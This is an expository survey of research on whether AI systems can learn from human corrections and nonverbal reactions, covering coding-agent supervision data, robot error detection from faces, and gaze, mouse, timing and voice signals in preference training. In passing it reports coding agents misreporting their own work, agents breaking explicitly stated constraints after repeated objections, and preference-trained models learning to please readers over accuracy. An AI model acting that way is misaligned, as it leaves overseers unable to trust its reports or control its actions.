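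Training models on answers informed by users' complaints helped on one test and hurt on another. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests that had led to complaints. In one version it saw only the request, and in the other it also saw the first answer and the complaint. They then trained smaller models on the new answers. The table gives the results for one of these, Vicuna-7B, trained on WildChat conversations. The two tests are MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, each with a follow-up, and WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users.

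| Training of Vicuna-7B | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| New answers written from the request alone | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New answers written with the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaint gave the best score on the short questions and the worst on the hard ones, lower than with no training. This may be because a correction can add a fact that was missing from the first message, as when a user replies "in JavaScript, not Python." If developers train a model to answer the first message as though it had included that fact, the model learns to guess. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that WildBench requests are mostly clear, and that a model trained to infer unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

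Wang and colleagues had more success by relying mainly on the fact that a user was dissatisfied. Their method, DRIFT, starts from an answer a user disliked. The model in training sees the complaint and an instruction to improve, then writes a new answer. Training makes the new answer more likely relative to the disliked one, and the updated model writes the new answers for the next round. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's WildBench score from 48.7 to 51.7. A rival method that trained the model towards answers users had liked lowered the score to 37.9 after two rounds.

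Two checks of DRIFT suggest that the content of the complaints contributed little. The method worked almost as well when the model wrote its new answers without seeing the complaint. It also produced gains on a dataset where GPT-4, rather than users, had scored the answers. DRIFT is therefore evidence that developers can use information about which answers failed. A reliable reading of a frown could also provide that information, and researchers trying to train models on gaze and mouse movement hope to get it from those signals.

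### Approving, interrupting and redirecting agents

People often correct agents, but mostly after the agent has stopped. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions between software developers and coding agents. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. They interrupted it during 4.5% of turns, and it stopped to ask for clarification in about 3%. The developers had all agreed to publish their logs, so they may not be typical.

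These rates can't be compared directly with the 18% from chat logs, because "pushback" covers more than repair and coding gives people more to check. But they show that typed correction has not become rare with newer models. Developers pushed back about as often in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code as in sessions where they wrote it all themselves.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study, found that new users interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users were also more likely to let it act without asking permission. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and interrupting when something looks wrong.

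Approval requests let a supervisor object before an agent acts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests to run a command or take a similar action, but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents. Most single commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself show that users are careless.

To see whether people were checking permission requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were working in a test environment with no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than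 usual. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product. In August 2026 it began making the automated check the default for new sessions on several plans. People on those plans now see fewer requests, so they have fewer chances to object while the agent is working.

### When review comes at the end

If the agent clearing out old files presents its plan first, the supervisor can object to item six, the budget, before it is deleted, much as Susan could correct Tess while the block was still in the air. If the agent instead works alone and then reports that it has removed 214 unused files, the supervisor first has to discover that the budget was one of them. They can then ask the agent to restore it, if there is a backup, and explain which files to leave alone next time.

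The time between an action and its review is usually short, but a model can take many steps in that time. Baumann and colleagues found that half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 20 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than 55 minutes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions, in which each prompt led to an average of about ten actions and 2,400 words of output. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. A supervisor who reads only the result may never learn of a bad decision about how to do the work.

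The agent's report can also be wrong. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done, and found that the agent had misreported its own work in 23% of them, for example by claiming that a feature was finished when it did not work.

Some corrections never reach the agent. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, developers discarded nearly 30% of the code that agents wrote. They may have discarded some of it because they changed their minds or didn't need it, not because it was wrong. But when a developer deletes a bad line without comment, the agent gets no explanation of what was wrong.

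All this typed pushback supports one reading in which text carries corrections well, though it also supports another. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) tested how much users' messages reveal about what they want. They built a simulated user from each of 89 recorded coding sessions and had it work with two new agents. One agent was told to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to, and the other was told to avoid them. The agent that avoided them did better in 66% of comparisons, against 50% by chance, on a score that combined the goals it met with the number of messages it needed. The typed objections therefore contained enough information to reconstruct some of what users wanted. The researchers had chosen sessions with at least one objection and a clear record of the user's reactions, so the result may not hold for quieter users.

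The other reading is that mistakes spread further before anyone corrects them. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* compared agents in code editors, where developers tend to work closely with them, with agents on the command line, where developers tend to delegate larger tasks. When command-line agents did damage, it affected the wider project in 31% of episodes, compared with 13% in editors, and outside systems in 8%, compared with 2%. Developers in the two settings also used different agents for different work, so closer supervision may not explain the difference.

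The two readings are compatible, since a correction can be clear and still arrive late. The delay was usually tolerable in these logs. Developers lost only effort or trust in about 90% of the episodes, and only 11 of the 16,118 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. Late corrections are riskier when an agent has access to live systems or irreplaceable files.

A faster or richer channel would help with only some of the episodes. In 27%, the agent misread what the developer wanted, and an earlier sign of unease might have prompted it to check. In 38%, it broke a constraint the developer had stated explicitly, and some agents kept doing so after repeated objections. More information about the developer's wishes would have helped less in those cases, because the agent already had the instruction. Such violations made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026,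 though the overall rate of episodes fell.

### Doubts that nobody typed

Rates of repair or pushback leave out users who stayed silent. Potts and Sudhof looked for failures in 100,000 WildChat conversations, whether or not the user had objected. In 79% of the failures they found, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Most failures remained invisible in this sense when they substituted answers from current models.

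Some of those users probably never noticed the problem, so a camera would have recorded no reaction to it. Others may have noticed but decided that a reply was not worth the trouble, and a frown or a sigh might have shown that they noticed. Chat logs cannot separate the two groups, so they cannot show how many failures a nonverbal signal would have revealed.

The missing cases also differ from the recorded ones. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* excluded problems that developers worked around without comment, and its researchers expect these to include many small coding errors that are quicker to fix by hand than to describe. The researchers also identified episodes by looking for pushback, so their finding that 91% of visible fixes followed pushback would leave out cases where agents corrected themselves before anyone objected.

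Even Anthropic's experiment, which planted a known danger, reports only whether each tester approved the command, not how many of the 910 who approved it hesitated first.

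## Can robots detect their errors from people's reactions?

A camera could record some of the hesitation that approval logs leave out. Roboticists have studied this possibility for more than a decade, because a robot that drops a cup may not detect the mistake, while a person standing beside it may wince. A robot can use such reactions only if they are visible and it interprets them correctly. Most people do react when they see a robot fail, but detecting a failure from someone's facial expression is difficult, especially when the system has no earlier recordings of that person.

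### How people react when a robot fails

People may have less reason to frown at a robot than at a colleague. In *Systematic analysis of video data from different human–robot interaction studies*, Giuliani, Mirnig and colleagues (2015) examined 201 videos from five experiments. The robots included a bartender and one that asked pedestrians for directions. The videos contained 578 errors. In about three quarters of them, the robot broke a social convention, for example by asking again for directions that someone had already given. The rest were technical failures.

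People mostly looked around, often back and forth between the robot and another person or an object. They smiled 314 times, grimaced 124 times and shook their heads only 39 times. One customer kept smiling while the robot bartender repeatedly asked his companion for an order. He stopped smiling when the experimenter announced a system error, although the robot went on asking.

People laughed an average of 0.22 times per error when they could see an experimenter and 0.01 times when they could not. They also nodded, tilted their heads and smiled more when an experimenter was visible. People in groups smiled and laughed more than people on their own. Giuliani and colleagues suggest that participants did not regard the robot as a partner that could interpret such signals. This fits Clark and Fox Tree's distinction between deliberate signals and unintended symptoms.

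However, the experimenter was always hidden in an assembly task and always visible in the bartender experiments, so the task may explain some of the difference. Some reactions were also more common when no experimenter was in view. People raised their eyebrows more than twice as often and looked at the robot's head far more.

A more recent experiment shows that people still react when no researcher is watching. For *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks. The robot sometimes forgot the capsule or failed to pick up the full cup. It made 43 errors in front of customers, who reacted to 42 of them.

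The researchers who coded these reactions knew when each error had happened. A robot would have to infer the error from the reaction, and several common reactions also occurred when nothing had gone wrong.

| Behavior | Share of the 43 errors | Share of the 39 visits, outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Talking | 49% | 54% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Physically helping the robot | 44% | 0% |
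| Looking shocked | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Using a phone | 5% | 38% |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because a visit lasted over five minutes on average and the first reaction to an error lasted about nine seconds. Smiles were therefore more concentrated around errors than the table suggests. Even so, a robot that treated every smile as a sign of an error would raise many false alarms, and one that relied on grimaces would miss most errors.

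The delay before people reacted was another difficulty. It averaged 19 seconds from when an error first became visible, but varied widely. Clark and Krych's Lego builders, by contrast, expected an answer within about a second. In 19 seconds, a robot may have done several other things that could have caused the reaction.

Customers on their own also explained less. They said something informative, such as what had caused the error, for 15% of the errors they saw, compared with 96% for customers in groups. Someone supervising an AI agent from a desk is usually alone, and may react without saying anything that would help the agent fix the problem.

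Three of the seven returning customers reacted with surprise when the robot succeeded at something it had previously got wrong, and one said "oh it worked this time". Stiber and colleagues interpret reactions as signs of a mismatch between what a person expects and what the robot does. An error is only one cause of such a mismatch.

People's speech also changes when a robot fails. In *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, Honig and Oron-Gilad (2018) list signs of trouble including falling silent, repeating a question and pronouncing words with exaggerated care. Text preserves the repeated question but not the careful pronunciation.

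### How EMPATHIC learns from faces

*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) built on TAMER, a method Knox and Stone introduced in 2009 that lets a person train a software agent by clicking buttons to mark good and bad behavior. Li and colleagues (2020) replaced the clicks with facial expressions, which a neural network classified as positive or negative. Their results suggested that an agent could learn from the trainer's face alone. But they had asked people to teach with their faces, so a smile was explicit feedback, much like a click.

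Cui and colleagues wanted reactions from people who were not trying to teach, so they told their 17 participants only that their reactions were being recorded for research. The participants watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. It earned $6 for collecting a passenger, lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and lost $5 for hitting a parked car. Participants' pay depended on these earnings, which gave them a reason to care and the researchers a known value for each event. The taxi kept switching between seeking passengers, roadblocks and parked cars, so it often made mistakes.

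Software measured the movements of each participant's face and head. A neural network then learned to estimate whether an event had been worth +6, −1 or −5, using a short stretch of this data that began at the event. The network received no information about the game, so the researchers could also try it on other tasks.

In the second stage, the system used these estimates to work out what the person wanted. It knew which kind of object the taxi had hit, but not what each kind was worth. Three values can be assigned to three kinds of object in six ways, and after each event the system updated the probability of every assignment:

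P(m | q, x) ∝ P(q | x, m) × P(m)

Here m is one of the six assignments, q is the reward event and x is the person's reaction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the taxi hits a parked car. From the viewer's face, the network estimates a 60% chance that the event cost $5, a 30% chance that it cost $1 and a 10% chance that it earned $6. If all six assignments started equally likely, at about 17% each, the two in which parked cars cost $5 rise to 30% each, the two in which they cost $1 fall to 15% each, and the two in which they earn $6 fall to 5% each. After more events, one assignment may become more likely than the others, and the taxi can plan its route accordingly.

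The researchers scored the rankings of the three objects with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the correct order, −1 for the reverse and 0 on average for guessing. They first tried the task themselves, watching participants' faces without knowing which object was which. The six researchers averaged 0.21, and only one, who scored 0.57, was clearly better than chance. The network also did better than chance on recordings it had not seen from the same 17 people (p = 0.0024).

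In a live test with ten new people, the taxi earned more than a randomly driven one in nine cases. In seven cases, the assignment the system ended up favoring would have led to the best driving. The test was informal because the pandemic had closed the laboratory, so the researchers recruited unpaid friends at home. Without the payments, these viewers had less reason to care how the taxi did.

Cui and colleagues then applied the network to a robot arm that was supposed to put only cans in a recycling bin. Fourteen of the original participants watched it, and the system scored each of eight arm movements by how positive their faces looked. When the researchers averaged the scores over all the viewers, the ranking matched the true one fairly well (tau of 0.70). With a single supervisor, errors in reading the face would not average out across viewers.

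The taxi task was easier than detecting errors in general because the system always knew when an event had happened and only had to decide how good it was. The same three kinds of event also kept recurring, so weak evidence could add up. An agent that deletes the auditors' budget does so only once, and a slight shift in the probabilities would not be enough to stop it.

The network also failed at a task closer to supervision. When the researchers trained it to tell whether each move was the best one available, it did no better than a model that always predicted the average. They suspect this was partly because a person's face can look almost identical at two successive moments that need different labels.

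People smiled often in these recordings, but their smiles were not strongly associated with good or bad events. Frowns tended to follow bad events, and nods tended to follow good ones. Several earlier systems had counted every smile as approval, so they could have rewarded an agent for mistakes that people found funny or frustrating.

### A reaction to something else

The taxi viewers only watched, but people who work alongside a machine also react to their own successes and mistakes. Candon, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences*, recorded 194 people by webcam as they played two games of Space Invaders, in which players shoot at descending aliens. A computer-controlled partner came over to help early in one game, but in the other it helped only after clearing its own side of the screen.

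The researchers tried to predict which partner each player preferred, or whether they had no preference. They measured success with an F1 score, which combines how many cases of an answer a model finds with how often it is right when it predicts that answer. They averaged the score over the three possible answers, and a perfect score is 1.

| Information given to the best-performing type of model | F1 score |
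|---|---|
| None (simple guessing strategies) | 0.25–0.33 |
| Survey answers | 0.50 |
| Survey answers and nonverbal behavior | 0.56 |
| Survey answers, nonverbal behavior and events in the game | 0.60 |

Adding nonverbal behavior to players' survey answers improved the results slightly, but the survey remained the most informative source. The improvement may also be smaller than it looks, because the researchers reported the best result for each kind of information and tried many more ways of processing the nonverbal data than the survey answers. One of the four types of model did worse with the nonverbal data than without it.

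In Robohub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon describes a woman playing a game who suddenly looked confused and upset because an alien had hit her ship and she had lost a life for the first time. A system that saw only her face might have concluded that she disliked what her partner was doing. Candon's team wanted to exclude that reaction when judging the partner, which is possible only with a record of the game. Similarly, a supervisor who frowns while reading an agent's plan may be reacting to the sixth item in the plan, an email that has just arrived or their own typing mistake.

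Candon found implicit feedback so hard to use on its own that she now combines it with explicit feedback. But players who could rate a robot during the game gave few ratings because they were busy playing. She suggests that it might be good to ask for a rating when a player visibly reacts.

### Faces the system has not seen before

Reported accuracy depends heavily on whether the system was trained on the same people it is tested on. For *The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI* (2023), Bremers, Parreira and colleagues had 54 people watch short videos, most of which showed a robot or a person failing at something. Although some viewers never reacted, a neural network identified reactions to failure with a precision of about 90% or more. But the same people appeared in the training and test data, so the network could learn how each of them looked when reacting.

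In *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge*, Parreira, Spitale and colleagues (2026) used recordings of 45 people from the same dataset and tested a similar network on nine people who were not in its training data. Its accuracy, averaged over failures and ordinary videos, was 50.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The network in the 2023 test classified single frames and this one classified whole clips, so the unfamiliar faces may not explain the entire drop.

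The 2026 challenge also tested whether people's faces show what they expect to happen. Viewers watched clips that stopped just before the outcome and predicted whether things would end well or badly. Given the faces of two viewers, one expecting a good outcome and one a bad outcome, the network would pick out the one expecting a bad outcome about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A warning of this kind would be valuable to a supervisor because it would come before the agent acted.

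ERR@HRI is a recurring competition in which organizers publish recordings and a basic model, and other teams try to beat that model. *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues, 2024) describes the first edition, which used conversations between 23 employees and a robot that coached them in well-being. The basic model for detecting the robot's mistakes was right 71% of the time. But mistakes took up only about 17% of the test recordings, so a model that never reported a mistake would have been right about 83% of the time. The organizers called their results slightly above chance.

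The second edition, *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025), covered systems closer to current AI assistants. It provided data from 16 hours of conversation with a social robot and a voice assistant, both of which used language models. The errors included interrupting people, misunderstanding them and not answering. The basic model used people's facial expressions, head movements, tone of voice and a transcript of their speech. It detected 39.5% of the errors made in conversations with five new people and raised 163 false alarms.

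These basic models are meant to be easy to beat, and competitors beat them in 2025 and 2026. Larger models trained on more people may do much better. Still, the difference in results between familiar and unfamiliar faces suggests that a system should be adapted to its user.

*Why the face?* (Parreira, Bremers and colleagues, 2025) tested whether robot errors could be detected from people's reactions using a camera worn around the neck, which films the chin and cheeks from below. Each participant spent about five minutes copying facial movements so that the system could learn to reconstruct their expressions. The error detector outperformed methods that used an ordinary camera, and worked especially well on people whose reactions were in its training data. Someone who supervises the same agent every day could provide such data, but would have to agree to wear or face a camera.

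### Why most alarms can be false

Even if a detector is much better than these, most of its alarms can be false, because errors are rare. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps and makes 20 errors. A detector that watches the agent's supervisor catches 80% of the errors, which gives 16 true alarms. It also raises a false alarm on 10% of the other 980 steps, which gives 98 false alarms. Only 16 of the 114 alarms, or 14%, are real.

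The table shows what happens when one part of this invented example changes.

| Change | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| The detector catches every error | 20 | 98 | 17% |
| It raises false alarms on 1% of correct steps instead of 10% | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| It watches only 100 risky steps, which include 10 of the errors | 8 | 9 | 47% |

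Catching more errors barely raises the share of alarms that are real, because false alarms still far outnumber true ones. Reducing false alarms raises it far more. A stricter threshold would do this but would usually also miss more errors. Knowing the context can remove false alarms while missing fewer errors than a stricter threshold would, for example by ignoring a frown that coincides with an incoming email. Watching only risky steps, such as deletions, also raises the share, but half the errors in the example then happen while the detector is off.

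The basic model in the 2025 challenge had a similar problem. Its F1 score of 0.24, and the detection rate and number of false alarms that Cao and colleagues report, imply that 34 of its 197 alarms, or about 17%, were correct. If a developer used such alarms directly as training data, most of the penalties would fall on correct behavior.

### Asking the person

When a person seems to react to an error, a robot can ask whether something is wrong. Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, built a robot arm that did this while it helped people assemble a bench and pack boxes. A camera tracked the person's face, and a language model looked for remarks that might be reactions to an error. If more than half of a four-second window looked like a reaction, and the arm was moving or had moved in the past three seconds, the arm paused and the robot asked a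 question such as "Is everything going according to plan?" If the person said that nothing was wrong, the system became less sensitive for a while.

The researchers compared this robot with one that waited for people to report errors, with 14 people using each. In the assembly task, the robot that watched for reactions detected errors after 9.0 seconds on average, compared with 11.2 seconds for the other robot. In the packing task, the averages were 4.8 and 6.7 seconds. Facial expressions and casual remarks accounted for 38.5% of its detections in assembly and 53.8% in packing, and the rest came from people reporting the errors.

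Asking also prompted corrections that people might otherwise have kept to themselves. One participant had not planned to report an error, doubting the robot could fix it, but answered "no" when the robot asked if things were going well. Another felt uncomfortable telling the robot it had made a mistake, and was relieved when it detected the mistake.

A false alarm here caused only a short pause and a question, and participants generally reacted well to the questions. But each session lasted only about 50 minutes, and people might become less patient over months of work. In the base-rate example, a supervisor would have to answer 98 unnecessary questions to catch 16 errors. That may be worthwhile before an agent deletes files, but probably not each time it opens one.

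### Errors that nobody notices

The robot that asked questions detected 100% of the errors in both tasks, but the researchers counted only errors that participants said they had noticed, and they excluded anyone who reported no errors. The result shows that the system responded well to people who knew something was wrong, but not how many errors both the person and the robot missed.

The other experiments also depend on people recognizing errors. Bremers and colleagues chose videos in which the failure was clear. The taxi viewers knew the penalty for every collision. In the test of people's expectations, the viewer's prediction was treated as the correct answer even when it was wrong, so even a perfect model would have repeated the viewer's mistakes. Some customers of the coffee robot also mistook deliberate behavior, such as its tight grip on the cup, for an error.

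*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) describes training a simulated robot arm with decoded brain signals, which people can produce without visibly reacting. The arm learned about as well as one trained with detailed, hand-designed rewards. Brain signals might reveal a doubt that someone hides or cannot put into words, but they would not reveal an error the person never noticed.

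Many of an AI agent's errors are harder to notice than a robot dropping a coffee capsule. For example, if an agent deleted 214 files, a person might not notice that the budget was among them.

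## Do gaze, mouse, voice and facial signals improve language models?

People react less visibly to a chatbot's answer than to a robot dropping a cup, but they may still scroll back, linger over a paragraph or sigh. Developers can record this behavior and train a language model on it later, or feed it to a model during the conversation so that it can respond immediately to a doubtful "yes". Recorded behavior has made it somewhat easier to predict which answers people prefer. In live conversation, the models researchers have tested often miss nonverbal signals or do little with them.

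### How preference training works

A reward model learns from people's choices between two answers to the same request, and gives each answer a score. In the standard version, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the chance that A is preferred is 50%. If A leads by 2, it is about 88%. Developers then train a language model to write answers that score highly. A simpler method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on the pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely.

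Most users never rate an answer, so developers would like to infer preferences from what people do while reading. This behavior might also show how sure people are of the choices they do make.

### Mouse paths and gaze

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reading behavior reveals preferences. The study analyzed 1,336 tasks by 59 crowd workers. In each task, a worker picked a topic and asked at least three questions about it. In 695 tasks, two chatbots answered side by side and the worker said which answer was better. In the rest, one chatbot answered. About ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse's position and where on the screen the worker was looking, as estimated by software from the worker's webcam.

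The researchers turned these recordings into features such as how long a worker spent on each answer and how far into it they read. Workers tended to spend longer on the answer they preferred and to read more of it. The researchers then used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict the worker's choice from these features.

To test whether better predictions led to better language models, the researchers used the predictions to train eight small models with DPO. The models answered 300 questions before and after this training, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini scored each answer out of 10.

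| Source of the preferences | Accuracy in predicting workers' choices | Average gain from DPO (points out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model using the text alone | 55% | 0.12 |
| Random forest without mouse data | 61% | 0.11 |
| Random forest without gaze data | 63% | 0.35 |
| Random forest with mouse and gaze data | 64% | 0.19 |
| The workers' own choices | – | 0.11 |

Mouse data helped more than gaze data largely because workers had to move the mouse into a long answer's text box to scroll through it, so the mouse followed their reading closely. With short answers, the mouse could rest anywhere, and the random forest relied more on gaze. Webcam estimates of gaze are also rough. The researchers kept workers whose calibration reached only 70% accuracy, because a stricter limit would have left less data.

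Chang and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 55% to 64% and that the gain from training rose from 0.12 to 0.35, but these improvements come from different reward models. The most accurate model, which used both mouse and gaze data, produced a gain of only 0.19. The researchers suspect that it learned from noise in the gaze data. Training on the workers' own choices, which are correct by definition, produced a gain of 0.11. The researchers attribute this to the lack of the confidence scores that a reward model provides, which let the training method give more weight to clear preferences. Each gain has a standard error of about 0.05, so the advantage of mouse data over text is probably real, but higher accuracy did not always bring a larger gain.

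The 64% may also be too high. The researchers picked the 50 most useful features by training on all the comparisons, including those they later used for testing. A random forest that used every feature was right 61% of the time. Some features also covered the moments when workers entered their ratings, so they may partly reflect the rating itself.

Predicting a rating for a single answer was much harder. The features explained only about 5% of the variation in workers' 1-to-5 ratings, partly because some workers rated higher than others and few varied their ratings within a session. This matters because chatbots usually show one answer and agents usually present one plan.

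### What an accuracy of 64% is worth

Accuracy makes the improvement look small, since 64% is not far above 55%. But a predictor that is right half the time on a two-way choice provides no information, so 55% is a very low starting point. Suppose that each answer is equally likely to win and that the predictor makes both kinds of error equally often. If it is right with probability p, the information it provides about each choice, in bits, is

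I = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

| Accuracy | Information per comparison |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 55% | 0.007 bits |
| 64% | 0.057 bits |
| 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit |

By this measure, the reward model with mouse and gaze data provides about eight times as much information as the text-only model, but less than 6% as much as the worker's own choice. Even in ideal conditions, a developer would need about 17 such predictions to match the information in one explicit choice.

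Developers may be able to collect far more than 17 times as many predictions as explicit choices, though. Google's developers rated only 0.6% of their coding assistant's answers. At that rate, explicit choices from 1,000 comparisons would provide 6 bits of information, while predictions from mouse and gaze data for all 1,000 would provide about 57.

A large dataset can average out random errors but not consistent ones. If people linger over confusing answers as well as good ones, a million recordings will contain the same bias as a thousand. Averaging also doesn't help when one supervisor is looking at one plan, because a single prediction is wrong 36% of the time.

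These figures also measure how well a model predicts preferences, which can differ from how well it identifies correct answers. Chang and colleagues chose topics that workers had probably heard of but did not know well, and chatbots whose answers seldom contained errors obvious to such readers. A worker could therefore prefer a fluent answer with a wrong date, and even a perfect reward model would predict that preference. A language model trained on such predictions may learn to please its readers even when that makes its answers less accurate.

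A small follow-up did measure factual accuracy. Human raters judged one model's answers to 30 questions and had to look up a claim from each answer online. They rated the answers as more relevant and better overall after the model had trained on predictions from mouse and gaze data. The answers also scored slightly higher for accuracy, but that difference was not statistically significant.

A person also has to read each answer before this reward model can score it, whereas an ordinary reward model can score millions of new answers without anyone reading them.

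### Earlier work with eye tracking

In the earlier *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) used gaze without mouse data. They improved reward models' accuracy on existing sets of preferences by adding likely eye movements generated by software. This generated gaze may help a reward model find the words that readers typically dwell on, but it cannot reveal that a particular person doubted a particular answer, because the software works from the text alone.

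*OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025) provides recordings of people reading answers that they then chose or rejected. The researchers examined whether people read chosen and rejected answers differently, and whether generated gaze shows the same differences. They recorded people in a laboratory with specialized equipment, which gives cleaner data than a webcam but is impractical for the general public. Mouse movements are far easier to collect, since any website can record them.

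### Response time as a sign of doubt

Websites can also record how long someone takes to decide. People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference, so a supervisor who takes nine seconds to type "ok" may be less sure than one who takes two.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to train reward models on differences in how quickly raters choose between two answers. Raw times are misleading because some people read more slowly and some answers are longer, so the method compares times only within groups of similar decisions, such as those by one rater. It ranks the decisions in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to put a larger gap between the two answers' scores when the decision was faster.

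In simulations where faster choices reflected stronger preferences, the method needed only 61–83% as much data as a standard reward model to perform equally well. But response times did not help on MultiPref, a collection of real preferences between chatbot answers from 227 crowd workers. The workers also rated the strength of each preference and gave reasons for it, and Kaufmann and colleagues think this extra work may have obscured how long they spent deciding.

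Agreement between raters was more informative than one person's slowness on the same data. Four people had judged each pair, and treating unanimous choices as stronger than split ones raised the reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a separate test, by 3 percentage points. Using the raters' own descriptions of their preferences as "clear" or "slight" added only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. However, agreement between raters isn't available to someone supervising an agent alone.

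*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect response time to help. It uses a standard model of decision-making in which evidence for the two answers builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold for one of them. The evidence builds faster when the person values the answers more differently. If we count each choice of B as +1 and each choice of A as −1, this model implies that

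average choice / average time = 2 × (r(B) − r(A))

Choices and response times together therefore show how much better one answer is than another, in a form that a system can use to adapt to people whose values are new to it. The paper proves that choices alone are not always enough for this.

The same model suggests why a single response time is hard to interpret. A person choosing between two equally good answers takes only about 30% longer on average than someone who would pick the better answer 88% of the time. Individual decision times vary by much more than that, even without differences in reading speed or interruptions. The theory also assumes several raters who share the same values, whereas usually one supervisor approves a plan once.

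### Silences and gestures described in text

A live signal is useful only if the model can interpret it. Eo and Lim (2026), in *Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning*, tested this with nonverbal replies written as text: three dots for silence, emoji for facial expressions and short descriptions in parentheses for movements. In one example, someone asks for help with moving house and the other person says nothing. The model has to choose among five interpretations, and the correct one is that the silence is an indirect refusal.

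| Type of reply | Average accuracy of the models |
|---|---|
| Silence | 45% |
| Facial expression | 51% |
| Movement | 67% |

People scored about 91% overall. The models had much less difficulty with indirect replies in words. Most recognized "Oh, my legs hurt" as a refusal when it was the reply to a request for help with moving, and they did almost as well as people on replies of this kind.

In more than half of the errors, the model chose a description that was accurate but uninformative, for example that one person asked a question and the other did not respond. Putting worked examples in the prompt helped the larger models, so some of the missing ability may be easy to add. The 15 models were from 2024 and 2025, and the best scored 76%, so current models may do considerably better.

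The test was also easier than real supervision in that the researchers told the models to assume that both people were taking part in good faith, which implies that every silence was deliberate. An AI agent can't assume this when a supervisor stops typing. The four models that the researchers retested without the good-faith instruction all did worse.

### Hesitation in a voice

Voice assistants can hear the slowness of the supervisor's "ye-es", which is lost in text. *Hear2Act* (Liu, Nayyeri et al., 2026) tested whether hearing such signals helps assistants make better decisions. In each of 480 scenarios, a simulated user asks for something, such as a cheap flight, but doesn't at first mention three other needs. The assistant can ask questions, make recommendations and settle on one of eleven options. It succeeds only if it chooses the best one.

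The researchers gave the simulated user two ways of reacting to an imperfect option. In one version, the user says, "That could work, though I'd prefer to travel during the day." In the other, a synthetic voice says only "That could work..." in a hesitant tone. The hesitation shows that something is wrong but not what, so the assistant has to ask.

The researchers tested two models that accept audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen2-Audio, and five that accept only text.

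| What the assistant received | Success of the two audio models | Success of the five text models |
|---|---|---|
| *User's doubts mostly audible only in the voice* | | |
| Transcript | 14.3% | 26.9% |
| Transcript and audio | 15.1% | – |
| Transcript and the model's own written judgment of the audio | 39.6% | – |
| Transcript and a correct label | 40.5% | 63.7% |
| *User's doubts in words* | | |
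| Transcript | 52.3% | 66.4% |

Adding the audio to the transcript made almost no difference, even though Qwen2.5-Omni could detect doubt in speakers' voices. When the researchers asked it directly whether speakers sounded satisfied, it was right 85% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Success rose sharply when a model first had to write down whether the user still had doubts and then use that note to decide what to do next.

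A correct label also changed how the text models behaved. With one, they settled on an inferior option in 27% of conversations, down from 70% without it, and asked for information 4.3 times per conversation instead of 1.8. They did nearly as well with the label as when the user had put the doubt into words.

However, part of the improvement did not depend on hearing anything. In 48 of the scenarios, the researchers gave the text models a label marking the user as still unsatisfied, whatever the user's actual reaction. Success rose from 35% without a label to 53%, compared with 68% for correct labels. More than half the benefit of correct labels therefore came from not taking "that could work" as final. The audio models may also have gained partly from stopping to consider whether the user was satisfied. Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues did not test that step on the transcript alone, so they could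 not say how much the sound contributed.

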